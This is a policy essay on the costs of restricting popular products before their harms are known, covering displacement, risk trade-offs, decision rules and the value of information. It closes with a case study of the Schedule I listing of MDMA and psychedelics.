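# The costs of restricting a popular technology before its harms are known

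## What a precautionary restriction is and how to count its costs

A precautionary restriction is a ban or limit that a government or company places on access to a product before anyone has established how much harm the product does. Governments have restricted drugs, young people's gaming hours, adult websites and social media accounts while researchers were still arguing about how much harm they did. The newest candidates are AI companions, which are chatbots that people use for a continuing relationship such as friendship or romance. Many people already use these products, so a restriction takes away something they have and, in most cases, chose.

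The Collaborative on Health and the Environment (2013), a network of health researchers and advocates, distinguishes "precaution" from "prevention", which it uses for action on known risks. Its examples of prevention include asbestos in the 1990s and smoking in the 1950s. The distinction is blurry in practice because a regulator may know that a product hurts some of its users but not how many, or how badly. Restricting such a product still counts as precaution here, because a decision about costs depends on the size of the harm as well as its existence.

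In 2000, the European Commission said that authorities should keep precautionary measures proportionate, examine the benefits and costs of acting and of not acting, and review the measures as new data arrive. According to EUR-Lex's *The precautionary principle*, an official summary of EU policy, consumers normally have to show that a product is dangerous, except with medicines, pesticides and food additives. Under the precautionary principle, however, authorities may require the producer to prove the absence of danger. Nobody can prove that about a product with many millions of users, because some of them will come to harm for unrelated reasons. The choice of who bears the burden of proof can therefore decide whether a product is restricted before anyone has counted the costs and benefits.

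### Two errors

Regulators who act before they know whether a product is harmful may restrict a harmless one or permit a harmful one. In the second volume of *Late lessons from early warnings* (2013), the European Environment Agency calls precautionary regulation that later turned out to be unnecessary a "false positive" and an early warning on which nobody acted a "false negative". Its examples of false negatives include lead in petrol.

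The agency's contributors also investigated 88 alleged false positives, as The Nature Institute recounts, to find out how common they are. By Irish Environment's account, they judged only four to be real false alarms and concluded that fear of false positives is misplaced. A hostile commentator on Cambridge Network's site objected that the agency had defined the term too narrowly for many cases to qualify. The count will also miss some false positives, because a restriction that ends a product's use also ends most of the evidence that could clear it. Injuries from a permitted product, by contrast, may eventually show up in hospitals and courts.

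Both terms also imply that a product is either harmful or harmless. Most disputed products do some harm and some good, and restricting a product that does real harm can still be a mistake if the harm is small compared with the costs of the restriction.

### What a restriction costs

The costs are easiest to see in ordinary cases. Some of the examples below concern official advice or well-understood hazards, so they are not strictly precautionary restrictions, but the same costs arise whenever someone limits access.

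Forgone benefit is the good that users would have got from the product without the restriction. In 2000 the American Academy of Pediatrics recommended that parents keep peanut from children until the age of three because it believed early exposure might trigger allergy. *Early Allergen Introduction in Delaware* describes this belief as well-intentioned and now disproven. Researchers later tested it in the LEAP trial, which randomly assigned 640 high-risk infants either to eat peanut every week or to avoid it for their first five years. At age five, according to *Food allergies around the world*, 17.2% of the avoiders had a peanut allergy, against 3.2% of the eaters. So 14 in every 100 avoiders had an allergy that eating peanut would have prevented, and nobody knew about this protection when the Academy made its recommendation.

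Displacement is the movement of users to another product or supplier. The most thoroughly worked example is a proposed rule for infants on aeroplanes. In the United States a child under two may fly on a parent's lap, and safety bodies have pressed for a rule requiring a restraint seat for each infant, which generally means buying another ticket. Newman, Johnston and Grossman (2003), in *Effects and Costs of Requiring Child-Restraint Systems for Young Children*, estimated that the rule would prevent about 0.4 child deaths a year. But some families would drive to avoid the extra fare, and on most of these trips driving is more dangerous than flying. In their base case, total deaths rose if more than 5.4% of families switched to driving. This threshold depends heavily on the assumptions. It rises to about 13% if each diverted flight adds 200 miles of driving rather than 300, and falls to about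 1% if these parents drive no more safely than the average American.

It is uncertain how many families would switch to driving. *Update of Safety Benefits & Tradeoffs* (2011), from the US aviation regulator, the FAA, assumed that a third would drive on trips under 500 miles and smaller shares on longer ones, about 14% overall. On those figures, the rule would add 72 deaths over ten years in the hope of saving one infant. The shares were guesses, and the FAA conceded that nobody had established how strongly price moves families between air and road. The National Transportation Safety Board had already rejected an earlier FAA analysis because it thought the estimate of how many families would drive was too high. But even if the added deaths were only a fifth of the 2011 estimate, the rule would cause about 14 deaths for each one it prevented.

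Stigma is the loss of standing, or the fear of losing it, that comes from being known as a user. Suppose a school bans phones but exempts a pupil with diabetes whose phone displays her blood sugar. She can still use her phone, but her classmates can now infer from each glance at the screen that she has a medical condition, and she may check it less often than she should. Counting the pupils who gave up their phones would miss this effect of the ban.

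Restrictions also burden people who were never the target. A 2006 American law moved pseudoephedrine, the decongestant in the original Sudafed, behind pharmacy counters because people can make methamphetamine from it. People with blocked noses could still ask for it without a prescription, but most did not. Fortune (2023) reported that pseudoephedrine held about a fifth of a $2.2 billion market in oral decongestants, and that phenylephrine, which stayed on the shelves, made up the rest. Phenylephrine in pill form appears not to work. Outside experts advising the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviewed several large studies in which it did no better than a placebo, as ABC News' *FDA says decongestant in many cold medicines doesn't work. So what does?* explained. The agency has proposed removing it, though FDA's *Key Information about Nonprescription, Over-the-Counter (OTC), Oral Phenylephrine*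 notes that companies may keep selling it until there is a final order. Whether the law was worth this burden on people with colds depends on how much methamphetamine it prevented.

The last cost is the evidence that a restriction prevents people from gathering. The advice to keep peanut from infants was overturned partly because of a difference between two countries. Peanut allergy was ten times as common among Jewish children in the United Kingdom as among those in Israel, who had similar ancestry but were fed differently as infants. According to *Early Peanut Introduction for Allergy Prevention*, this contrast directly inspired the LEAP trial. If Israeli parents had also kept peanut from their babies, the mistaken advice might have lasted much longer. After authorities reversed it, peanut allergy among young American children fell from 0.79% to 0.53% and then to 0.45%, according to epocrates'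 *Early allergen introduction linked to decline in pediatric food allergy rates* (2025). These are before-and-after comparisons, so other changes may have contributed, but the decline is consistent with the trial.

### One risk for another

On displacement, Graham and Wiener (1995) argued in *Risk vs. Risk* that policies against one danger regularly create others, and proposed that regulators analyse them together. They called the danger a policy aims to reduce the "target risk" and the dangers it creates "countervailing risks". Esty's 1996 review of the book, *What's the Risk in Risk?*, explains that they classify countervailing risks by whether the harm is of the same kind as the target risk and whether it falls on the same people.

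- An *offset* returns the same kind of harm to the same people. A family avoids the extra air fare and dies on the road.
- A *substitution* exposes the same people to a different harm. A city that chlorinates its water less lowers its residents' risk of cancer and raises their risk of infection.
- A *transfer* moves the same harm to other people. By 1997 passenger-side airbags in American cars had saved 164 lives and killed 32 children, according to figures that Wiener (1998), in *Managing the Iatrogenic Risks of Risk Management*, cites from the US transport department.
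- A *transformation* changes both the harm and who bears it. Wiener's example is a ban on asbestos, which might prevent cancers but deprive motorists of the best lining for brake pads.

Wiener does not vouch for all of these examples and suspects that people have exaggerated some of them. He writes that regulation had almost surely done more good than harm over the previous three decades, and he does not think it usually backfires. His aim is the largest possible net reduction in risk. Sometimes changing the product achieves this better than choosing between the two risks. Weakening an airbag saves children but puts adults at greater risk, while a "smart" airbag could protect both.

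A competent regulator can overlook a countervailing risk because the new harm often falls outside its mandate, on scattered people who have no voice in the decision. Esty finds the book convincing on this point. UCSF (2003) quotes a blunter version from David Bishai of Johns Hopkins, who wrote in an editorial on the child-seat study that the infant killed on the road "will not haunt anybody in the world of aviation safety".

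Esty is less impressed by the remedy, complaining that the advice to "treat the whole patient" is too abstract to be of much use. Any method that compares risks only with other risks also leaves out much of what people get from a popular product, such as companionship, amusement or time saved, because these benefits don't protect them from a risk. An explicit sum can include these benefits.

### The net-gain formula

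Suppose 100 people use a product, and each gets a benefit *b* and suffers a harm *h*, measured in the same units. After a restriction, *r* of them stop, *s* switch to an alternative, and the rest keep using the product, either because they circumvent the restriction or because it does not affect them. The alternative gives each user a benefit *b'* and does harm *kh*, where *k* is its harm relative to the original product, so *k* = 2 means it is twice as harmful.

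| Users | Number | Value to each before | Value to each after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop | r | b - h | 0 | h - b |
| Move to the alternative | s | b - h | b' - kh | -(b - b') - h(k - 1) |
| Carry on | 100 - r - s | b - h | b - h | 0 |

Multiply each change by the number of people, add the results and subtract the fixed costs *F*:

**Net gain = h[r - s(k - 1)] - rb - s(b - b') - F**

The term in square brackets is the effect on harm. People who stop using the technology reduce harm, and people who move to a substitute increase it if *k* is above 1. The next two terms count the forgone benefit, since people who stop lose all of the benefit and people who move lose part of it. *F* covers enforcement, burdens on people the restriction did not target, and any stigma or inconvenience for users who carry on. Evidence that nobody gathers is hard to include in the sum because its value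 depends on what it would have shown.

Suppose that 40 users stop and 30 move, that the alternative is 1.5 times as harmful (*k* = 1.5), that *b* is 1 and *b'* is 0.8, and that *F* is 5. These numbers are invented, but researchers can measure *r* and *s*, as they have for age checks on adult websites. The bracket comes to 40 - 15 = 25. The forgone benefit is 40 for users who stop and 6 for those who move, and adding the fixed costs brings the total to 51. The net gain is 25*h* - 51, so the restriction does more good than damage only if *h*, the harm per user, exceeds 2.04, which is called the break-even harm.

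So the product has to do about twice as much harm as good before this restriction is worth having. An average user would be better off without the product once *h* passed 1, but restricting it in this way at a harm of 1.5, for example, would still make matters worse. If users only stopped or carried on, and there were no fixed costs, break-even harm would be 1. The fixed costs raise it to about 1.13. The smaller benefit of the alternative raises it to about 1.28, which is also the result of the full example when *k* is 1. The extra harm of the alternative raises it from 1.28 to 2.04.

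| Relative harm k | Net gain | Break-even harm |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 55h - 51 | 0.93 |
| 1 | 40h - 51 | 1.28 |
| 1.5 | 25h - 51 | 2.04 |
| 2 | 10h - 51 | 5.1 |
| 2.33 or more | never positive | none |

The last row follows from the term in square brackets, which is zero when *k* equals 1 + *r*/*s*, here 1 + 40/30, or about 2.33. At that value, the 30 people who moved add as much harm as the 40 who stopped remove. Above it, the restriction increases total harm whatever the size of *h*, and a larger *h* makes the increase larger.

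This conclusion assumes a fixed ratio between the two harms. If researchers discover that the restricted product is more dangerous than they had thought, but learn nothing new about the alternative, *h* rises, *k* falls, and the case for restriction gets stronger. Anyone using the formula therefore has to check whether each new piece of evidence bears on one product or both. A regulator can also lower *k* directly by making the alternative safer or steering people towards a better one, which at *k* = 0.5 brings break-even harm below the benefit itself.

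### Limits of the sum

The formula uses averages, but users differ. Suppose the average harm is 3, which is well above break-even and gives a net gain of 24 in the example. Suppose this average comes from ten of the 100 users suffering a harm of 30 each and the other ninety suffering none. If all ten stop, the net gain is 249. If all ten carry on, the restriction prevents no harm and the net loss is 51. If all ten move to the more harmful alternative, the net loss is 201. The result therefore depends on which users stop as well as how many. The people most attached to a product may well be the least likely to give it up, and for some products they may also be those it harms most.

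In the same example, harm to a few outweighs mild benefit to many. Nine users in ten would truthfully tell a survey that the product does them no harm, yet the total harm is three times the total benefit. Some people would go further and say that no amount of mild enjoyment can justify a death. The formula cannot settle whether they are right, because it assumes that benefits and harms can be measured on the same scale.

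The benefit is also hard to measure. Italy banned ChatGPT for about four weeks in 2023, and economists used the interruption to estimate what programmers had lost. Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023), in *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, studied over 8,000 users of GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, in Italy and other European countries. Italians' output fell by about half in the first two business days and then recovered, while the use of tools for bypassing blocks rose. *Beyond Code* (2025) reports that productivity fell by 8.7%. Both figures probably understate the loss to programmers who stopped using ChatGPT, because they also count Italians who got around the ban. For this reason, *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024) treats its own estimates of the ban's effects as a lower bound. It also reports different effects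 for experienced and less experienced programmers, and discusses distraction by ChatGPT as one possible explanation. If ChatGPT is a distraction for a programmer, *b* is negative for that person and the ban made them better off.

Other items cannot be measured. Sunstein (2024) describes how the US transport department justified a rule to improve drivers' view behind their cars. The standard value of a statistical life, about $9 million, seemed too low for very young children, and it left out the lifelong anguish of parents who had run over their own child. The department also cited easier parking, which it could not quantify, and fairness to old and disabled people, who have unusual difficulty protecting themselves. These values favoured the rule, but a restriction can also cause losses that would be as hard to price, such as the loss of a companion or of privacy. *Circular A-4*, the US government's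 guidance on regulatory analysis, warns officials that "you cannot conduct a good regulatory analysis according to a formula", a sentence that *Guidance Is Not Enough* considers among the most important in the document.

The formula can still help officials reason when *h* is unknown, as it is by definition in a precautionary restriction. They can estimate the other quantities, calculate the break-even harm and ask whether the true figure could plausibly be that high. Sometimes the answer will be obvious. If the plausible range runs from well below break-even to well above it, they need another rule for choosing under uncertainty.

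## Arguments for and against acting before the evidence is in

The best-known rule for acting under this kind of uncertainty is the precautionary principle, which has a weak form and a strong one. Governments adopted the weak form at the 1992 Earth Summit in Rio de Janeiro. Under Principle 15 of the summit's declaration, "lack of full scientific certainty" is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage (GDRC, *The Rio Declaration*). A government can accept this and still decide not to restrict a product, but it needs a reason other than scientific uncertainty.

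The usual source for the strong form is SEHN's *Wingspread Statement*, which about 35 scientists, lawyers, policymakers and environmentalists drew up in 1998 at a conference the network convened in Wisconsin. It drops Rio's requirements that the threatened damage be serious and the measures cost-effective, and adds that whoever proposes an activity, not the public, "should bear the burden of proof". On this view, the maker has to show that a product is safe before people may use it.

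Sunstein (2003) points out in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* that how heavy the burden of proof on a maker is depends on what the maker has to show. A drug company runs trials to show that a medicine treats a specific condition without doing too much harm. There is no agreed equivalent for a video game or a social network, so a regulator could keep asking for more proof indefinitely.

European courts have taken a position between the two. Under the wording quoted in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025), authorities may restrict a product when studies are inconclusive but real harm to public health remains likely if the risk materialises. The measures must be objective and non-discriminatory. This rule allows a government to act but does not require it to, and does not specify when it should.

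### The case for acting early

The argument for restricting a popular product before anyone has measured its harm usually rests on four premises:

- Some of the harm is irreversible.
- Good studies take years.
- Children grow up in the meantime.
- The more popular a product becomes, the harder it is to restrict.

The economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher gave the classic analysis of irreversibility in 1974, using the example of a government deciding whether to build on wild land. If the government holds off, it can still build if it later learns that building would be worthwhile, but if it builds, it cannot restore the land after learning that it was worth more wild. Holding off therefore has a value beyond its expected benefits, even for a government that does not mind taking risks, because it leaves the government free to use what it learns.

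One argument for restricting a product early is that harm is harder to undo than a restriction. This reasoning favours whichever option is easier to undo, which isn't always the restriction. A death is permanent, but most people recover from lost sleep, and a government that permits a product this year can restrict it next year, after whatever harm it does in the meantime. Restrictions can also be hard to undo. A company that has closed a service may never reopen it, and a legislator may get little thanks for repealing a child-safety law. The argument holds for the gravest harms, so anyone relying on it needs some evidence that the product causes them.

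The claim that studies take years has better support. Amy Orben, a psychologist at the University of Cambridge who studies young people and technology, gives an example in a 2025 Nature column, *The fight to keep big tech in check*. Two years after TikTok launched in the United Kingdom, it had 17.7 million monthly users there, 26% of the population. Data that could show whether such an app causes harm take years to collect, and Orben finds that funders pay for the work only once public concern has passed a critical threshold. Even then, the results may be inconclusive. *Informing Policy Responses to Digital Technology Use and Youth Mental Health*, a review of five years of research, concludes that methodological limitations still prevent robust causal claims. This is also a problem for advocates of a temporary restriction, because a ban that lasts until the evidence is in may turn out to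 be permanent.

Children grow up while researchers work. A twelve-year-old will be fifteen by the end of a three-year study, too late for its findings to protect her early teens. But she also cannot get those years back if the product was good for her and the government took it away. The shortness of childhood makes both wrongly waiting and wrongly restricting more serious, but it does not show which mistake is more likely.

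The last premise comes from David Collingridge, who wrote in 1980 that by the time a technology's unwanted effects become apparent, control has become "very difficult, expensive and slow". By then, the rest of society has adjusted to the technology. *The Sisyphean Cycle of Technology Panics* (Orben, 2020) illustrates the point with British plans to keep children off pornographic websites, which would have required databases of highly sensitive personal information. Governments do eventually restrict entrenched products, as they did with lead in petrol, but the products can do a great deal of damage first.

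An entrenched product is hard to restrict, though, partly because people have built their lives around it, and taking it away would hurt them as well as provoke political resistance. The premise that delay makes control harder is also strongest for a product that is still spreading. Once nearly everyone who wants it has it, waiting another two years for a study may not make control much harder. Collingridge himself favoured technologies that are flexible and easy to correct, and did not conclude that governments should ban things early. Applied to law, his preference for flexibility would favour restrictions that a government can easily lift.

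Even if all four premises are true, the argument needs another one, which its advocates often leave unstated: that the restriction would reduce harm.

### If restrictions are risky too

Sunstein objects to the strong form of the precautionary principle, which obliges governments to regulate any possible threat to people or the environment, however speculative the evidence and however high the cost. He accepts the weak form as a truism, though a useful one against people who demand certainty before spending any money. Critics usually complain that the strong form would be ruinously expensive, but Sunstein thinks the more basic problem is that it "leads in no direction at all".

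Nuclear power might cause a catastrophe, so the strong precautionary principle requires a ban. But a country without nuclear power may burn more coal, which endangers health too, so the principle also forbids the ban. In 2001 the head of the US Environmental Protection Agency worried that strict limits on arsenic in drinking water would force small water companies to close and leave their customers digging wells that contained even more arsenic. Testing new drugs for longer protects patients from bad drugs but also deprives them of good ones. In each case the precaution creates a possible risk of its own, so a regulator who applied the principle consistently could neither act nor refrain from acting.

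Sunstein argues that people believe the precautionary principle gives guidance because they look at one risk at a time. They also mind losses more than they value equivalent gains, so they give more weight to the possible damage from a new technology than to its possible benefits. This explanation fits popular products less well, because their users already have the benefit and will feel its removal as a loss. Loss aversion should therefore protect a popular product better than a new one, but this may not hold for products used mainly by children, who can't vote.

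Philosophers have tried to defend the principle by narrowing it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* describes Stephen Gardiner's version, under which decision-makers should pick the option with the best worst case only if four conditions hold. They have little or no idea of the probabilities, and they care relatively little about gains above the minimum that this option guarantees. The options they reject have unacceptable possible outcomes, and all the outcomes they consider are realistic. Hopster notes that other philosophers impose similar plausibility tests, including one that Henry Shue calls the "anti-paranoia requirement".

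Gardiner's conditions avoid paralysis, but popular products will rarely meet them, because people care a good deal about what they gain from such products above the guaranteed minimum. In *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle* (2014), the philosopher of science Daniel Steel objects that when the conditions are met, the decision is so easy that several rival rules would agree on it, so the conditions don't help with harder decisions, where the rules disagree.

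Steel's own version of the precautionary principle lets regulators vary how much evidence they need, how bad the harm must be, and what precaution follows. Two constraints stop them from justifying whatever they like. Consistency requires that the rule used to justify a precaution doesn't also forbid it. Efficiency requires regulators to choose the cheaper of the precautions that pass this test. For example, a regulator might propose requiring a separate seat for every infant on an aeroplane, based on a rule that forbids any arrangement that some evidence suggests will kill infants. That rule forbids holding a baby on one's lap, but it can't justify the seat requirement because it forbids that too. The requirement would lead some families to drive instead, and infants could die in crashes.

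This is a real answer to Sunstein because it lets regulators reject some precautions and keep others, but much depends on how they define the harm. In his review of the book for Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, the philosopher Neil Manson objects that Steel never explains what makes an outcome catastrophic. Steel applies the word to climate change but not to a carbon tax that might cost 1% to 3.5% of world output, and Manson asks how anyone is supposed to compare the two. The comparison is harder for popular products, because the choice is often between a modest loss to many people and a severe harm to a few. A regulator who counts only severe harms will see nothing wrong with a restriction that may fail the test once modest losses are counted.

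Steel also says that people who study the side effects of regulation look only for bad ones. Manson replies that this objection applies to those people and not to the method, and he seems right, because displacement can count in favour of a restriction in the net-gain formula. If teenagers stop playing a game and go out to play football instead, *k* is probably well below 1.

### Three rules for choosing

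Decision theory offers more precise rules. In the earlier example of 100 users, the net gain from restriction was 25*h* - 51, where *h* is the harm per user and each user's benefit is 1. Suppose officials know that *h* is either 0.5 or 4, but not which. Restriction loses 38.5 if *h* is 0.5 and gains 49 if *h* is 4. The table gives the total value to society in each case, along with the regret, which is how far that total falls short of the best officials could have achieved had they known *h*.

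| | Value if h = 0.5 | Value if h = 4 | Worst value | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permit | 50 | -300 | -300 | 49 |
| Restrict | 11.5 | -251 | -251 | 38.5 |

*Expected value* weights each outcome by its probability. If *p* is the probability of high harm, restriction has the higher expected value when 49*p* is greater than 38.5(1 - *p*), which is when *p* is above 44%.

*Maximin* picks the option with the best worst case. Restriction wins by -251 to -300, whatever the chance of high harm. A one-in-a-million chance would be enough, which is why even defenders of maximin generally want conditions like Gardiner's attached to it. (The rule has to use total values. Someone who applied it to the net gains alone would compare a possible loss of 38.5 with a certain zero and reach the opposite answer.)

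*Minimax regret* picks the option whose largest regret is smallest. This is again restriction, whose largest regret is 38.5, compared with 49 for permitting the product. The probabilities still make no difference, but the size of the forgone benefit does. That is one reason Chisholm and Clarke, whose 1993 paper the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses, prefer this rule to maximin as a basis for precaution. If the lower possible harm were 0 rather than 0.5, the regret from a needless restriction would be 51, and minimax regret would switch to permitting the product. Maximin would still restrict it. A small change in what officials regard as the best realistic case can therefore reverse the answer under minimax regret, and they should expect companies and campaigners to argue about it.

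Maximin sometimes recommends less intervention than minimax regret. The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson imagines a dying lake that a chemical might save, though the chemical would harm the animals that drink from it. He values the death of the lake at -12 and the side effects at -5. The worst outcome is -17, which occurs if officials add the chemical and the lake dies anyway, so under maximin they leave the lake alone. Under minimax regret they add the chemical, because the regret from failing to save a lake they could have saved is 7, while the regret from treating it needlessly is only 5. Hansson thinks leaving the lake alone is the precautionary choice.

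The economist Charles Manski, who helped bring minimax regret into policy analysis, points out that governments need not treat everyone alike. In the example, they could restrict the product for 56% of users and leave it available to the rest. Their regret would then be about 21.6 whichever harm was the true one, well below the 38.5 from restricting it for everybody. If they chose the groups at random, they could also compare them and adjust the policy as they learned, which Manski calls adaptive diversification. People may object that a lottery is an unfair way to decide who keeps a product, though a government can partly address this by phasing a rule in at different times in different places. The calculation also assumes that costs are proportional to the number of people restricted, which may be false if friends all need to be on the same network.

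Policymakers can also take a middle course between expected value and maximin. Buchak (2019), in *Weighing the Risks of Climate Change*, argues that they should give extra weight to bad outcomes without ignoring good ones. In one of her illustrations, a cautious person weights the improvement from a worse outcome to a better one by the square of its probability. If officials did this in the example, they would restrict once the chance of high harm passed about 25%, rather than 44%. Buchak defends this caution for choices on behalf of people whose attitudes to risk are unknown, such as future generations. The case for it is less clear for adults who have already chosen to use a product, since their choice is some evidence of the risks they will accept.

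All of these rules assume that restriction helps if the harm is high. If users instead switch to an alternative that is 2.5 times as harmful as the restricted product, the net gain becomes -5*h* - 51, so restriction loses 53.5 at low harm and 71 at high harm. Restriction is then the worse choice under expected value, maximin, minimax regret and Buchak's rule. A regulator who is unsure what users will switch to may therefore benefit more from finding out than from deciding how cautious to be.

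### What a study is worth

Suppose the chance of high harm is 40% and *k* is back at 1.5. Restriction would lose 3.5 on average, so officials following expected value would permit the product. Now suppose they could learn the true harm for certain from a study. They would restrict the product only if the harm was high, which would gain 49 in 40% of cases and nothing in the rest, for an average of 19.6. This average is the value of information, the most that any study of *h* could be worth to them.

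The study's value falls during the wait. If the gains and losses are spread evenly over ten years and the study takes two, it comes too late to prevent two years of harm and is worth at most 15.7. Its value also falls if it may be wrong. A study that takes one year and is right 80% of the time is worth about 10, while one that takes five years and is right 95% of the time is worth 8.7. Kucharski, in *Do we need more 'aluminium-standard' evidence?*, quotes a stronger view from Chris Whitty, England's chief medical officer during the COVID-19 pandemic, who thought one paper that was 80% right before a decision was worth ten that were 95% right after it. That undervalues the later papers if governments are willing to change their minds.

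Restricting a product before studying it can be the wrong choice even when the product is probably harmful. At a 60% chance of harm, immediate restriction alone gains 14 on average, while permitting the product during a perfect two-year study and then acting on the result gains 23.5. Restricting at once and lifting the restriction if the study clears the product gains the most, 26.3, but only if researchers can still do the study. If the restriction prevents the study, the gain is only 14, and officials would have done better to permit the product for those two years.

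This reasoning supports early transparency rules, which help produce the evidence and normally take much less from users than a ban does. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) argues that postponing such rules because they are "not evidence-based" is counterproductive. Sunstein suggests matching the response to the strength of the evidence, so that weak evidence of harm supports research, somewhat stronger evidence supports disclosure of the risk, and even stronger evidence supports controls.

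### Why the evidence comes late

In 1941 the American paediatrician Mary Preston reported on hundreds of children aged 6 to 16 and concluded that more than half were severely addicted to crime dramas on the radio and in films. She wrote that many of them consumed these "much as a chronic alcoholic does drink". In 1954 the psychiatrist Fredric Wertham blamed comic books for juvenile delinquency, and his work helped bring about laws restricting them. Adolescent aggression remained a problem, and the public later blamed television and then video games.

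Orben uses this history to explain why research on new technologies makes so little progress. The public becomes alarmed. Politicians gain attention by taking up the cause but leave scientists to find the answers. The scientists have no theory that carries over from the last technology, so they start again with crude questions, such as whether radio as a whole harms children as a whole. Before they finish, a newer technology arrives and everyone moves on to it.

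Orben's history shows that alarm is weak evidence of harm, since people have felt it about nearly every new medium. It does not establish that the alarms were all false. People stopped worrying about radio because television came along, not because anyone had shown that radio was harmless. Steel draws on a different history, that of health and environmental hazards, in which societies more often suffered from too little precaution than from too much. Someone who thinks of social media as a kind of pollutant will start with a much higher estimate of the chance of serious harm than someone who thinks of it as a kind of comic book, and in the example above that estimate can determine the conclusion.

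*Law Proofing the Future* (2026) argues that societies have mostly adapted to new technologies without preemptive legislation, and that lawmakers should apply existing general law to them instead of writing new statutes. This would avoid many needless restrictions. But an injured user who sues will usually have to show that the product caused the injury. If good evidence about causes arrives years late, any protection that depends on it will be late too.

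In 2020, Orben called the precautionary principle extreme and complained that it often neglects benefits, but she also thought that waiting for full evidence was impossible. In *Fixing the science of digital technology harms*, a 2025 paper in *Science*, she and the computer scientist J. Nathan Matias put more of the blame for the delay in evidence on companies. According to the University of Cambridge, they describe a cycle in which companies underfund safety research and obstruct access to data, so independent scientists cannot produce causal evidence in time. Without that evidence, governments find it harder to regulate, and companies have even less reason to pay for safety research.

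Orben and Matias propose public registries in which people can report harms, much as they report polluted waterways, and independent lists that rank products by their potential for harm. Their main proposal is "minimum viable evidence". Panels of experts, the public or affected communities would decide how much evidence is enough to start testing interventions. The panels would ask for less if a company obstructed research or hid its own safety tests. This moves part of the burden of proof to the company, which can hand over its data even if it can't prove that its product is safe.

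The registries seem the weaker idea. Researchers cannot tell from a list of reported injuries how many users came to no harm, and a registry in 1941 would presumably have collected many reports of harm from radio. Researchers could still use a registry to find a rare and severe injury that a survey of average users would miss.

Lowering the evidence threshold for testing a restriction is easier to defend than lowering it for a ban, because a test can end after a few months and affects fewer people. Researchers can also learn things from a test that they can't learn by studying the unrestricted product. If they limit an app for some users but not others, they can observe how many stop using it, how many get around the limit and what the rest use instead.

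## MDMA and psychedelics in Schedule I: the cost of research not done

In the earlier example, restricting a product at once was the best policy if researchers could still study it and a much worse one if they couldn't. American law on psychedelic drugs has come close to the second case. The Controlled Substances Act of 1970 places drugs in five legal classes, or schedules, which determine who may make, prescribe, study or possess them. A drug belongs in Schedule I, the strictest, if it meets three tests:

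- It has a high potential for abuse.
- It has no currently accepted medical use in treatment in the United States.
- It lacks accepted safety for use under medical supervision.

Heroin, LSD, psilocybin (the active ingredient of "magic" mushrooms) and MDMA (ecstasy) are all in Schedule I. Doctors can use drugs in the other four schedules, which run from cocaine and morphine in Schedule II down to some codeine cough medicines in Schedule V. Two of the three tests concern a drug's standing in medicine, so a fairly safe drug that doctors have never adopted can end up under stricter control than a dangerous one they use every day. The same happens in the UK, where heroin is in Schedule 2 because doctors use it for pain, while psilocybin is in the stricter Schedule 1.

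### Research before the ban

The Swiss company Sandoz began supplying LSD to psychiatrists in 1947. By the mid-1960s, psychiatrists had published more than a thousand papers covering some 40,000 patients, but few of these studies had a proper control group. There was less research on psilocybin, and it was no more rigorous. Timothy Leary's team at Harvard gave the drug to 32 prisoners in Concord, Massachusetts, and reported that fewer of them than expected went back to prison. Rick Doblin, a prominent campaigner for psychedelic medicine, checked the records three decades later and found no such effect.

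The best evidence from the period concerns alcoholism. The British psychopharmacologist David Nutt notes that researchers had tested LSD as a treatment in six clinical trials, and that a later meta-analysis found an effect as large as that of any current treatment (Nutt (2015), in *Illegal Drugs Laws*). The trials had 536 participants in total. At the first follow-up, 59% of those who took LSD had improved, compared with 38% of the controls, but by twelve months the difference was no longer statistically significant.

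American research on giving psychedelics to people had practically ended by the late 1970s. It restarted in 1990, when the psychiatrist Rick Strassman began giving the psychedelic DMT to volunteers in New Mexico. The ban only partly explains this gap. Sandoz stopped supplying LSD in 1965, five years before Schedule I existed. A 1962 law also required controlled trials as proof that a medicine works, and LSD therapists had trouble producing them. The historian Matthew Oram gives this difficulty more weight than the ban. Schedule I seems a better explanation of why so few people resumed the research than of why it declined.

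### The MDMA hearings

MDMA is a clearer case because therapists were already using it when the government restricted it. Merck had patented the compound before the First World War but done little with it. In the late 1970s American therapists began giving it to patients, who often found it easier to talk about painful memories. The therapists published very little. George Greer, a psychiatrist, and his colleague Requa Tolbert described 29 patients who all reported some benefit, but there was no control group.

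By 1984 people were also buying MDMA in Texas bars. That July the Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) proposed placing it in Schedule I, and officials later said they hadn't known psychiatrists were using it. A group of psychiatrists and academics demanded a hearing. Before the hearing was over, the DEA used a new emergency power to put MDMA in Schedule I from 1 July 1985. It cited the spread of recreational use and a study in which a related drug, MDA, damaged nerve endings in rats' brains. Nobody knew whether MDMA did anything similar to people at the doses they took, so the restriction was precautionary.

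Francis Young, the administrative law judge who heard the evidence, concluded in May 1986 that MDMA met none of the three tests, and recommended Schedule III. This would have kept the drug controlled while leaving doctors and researchers much freer to work with it. The head of the DEA, John Lawn, refused. He reasoned that MDMA had no accepted medical use because the FDA had not approved it. But a company has to apply for FDA approval to market a drug, and none had applied for MDMA. In 1987 a federal appeals court ruled that the lack of approval did not by itself mean that MDMA had no accepted medical use. MDMA left the schedules for a few months, until Lawn revised his reasoning and put it back in Schedule I in March 1988.

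Recreational use continued after the ban, and in 2001, 9.2% of American students in their final year of school had taken ecstasy in the past year. The figure might have been higher without the ban, but the ban probably stopped a larger share of supervised use than of unsupervised use, because therapists, unlike people at parties, risked losing their professional licences. Supervised use had the better chance of doing good, and it was unsupervised use that had alarmed the DEA. Some therapists carried on illegally, and their patients had nobody to complain to if something went wrong.

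### How the ban obstructs its own review

In 1992 the DEA adopted a five-part standard for "accepted medical use", which requires adequate and well-controlled studies showing that the drug works. Schedule I makes such studies harder to run, so a drug can stay in Schedule I because the studies needed to move it out haven't been done.

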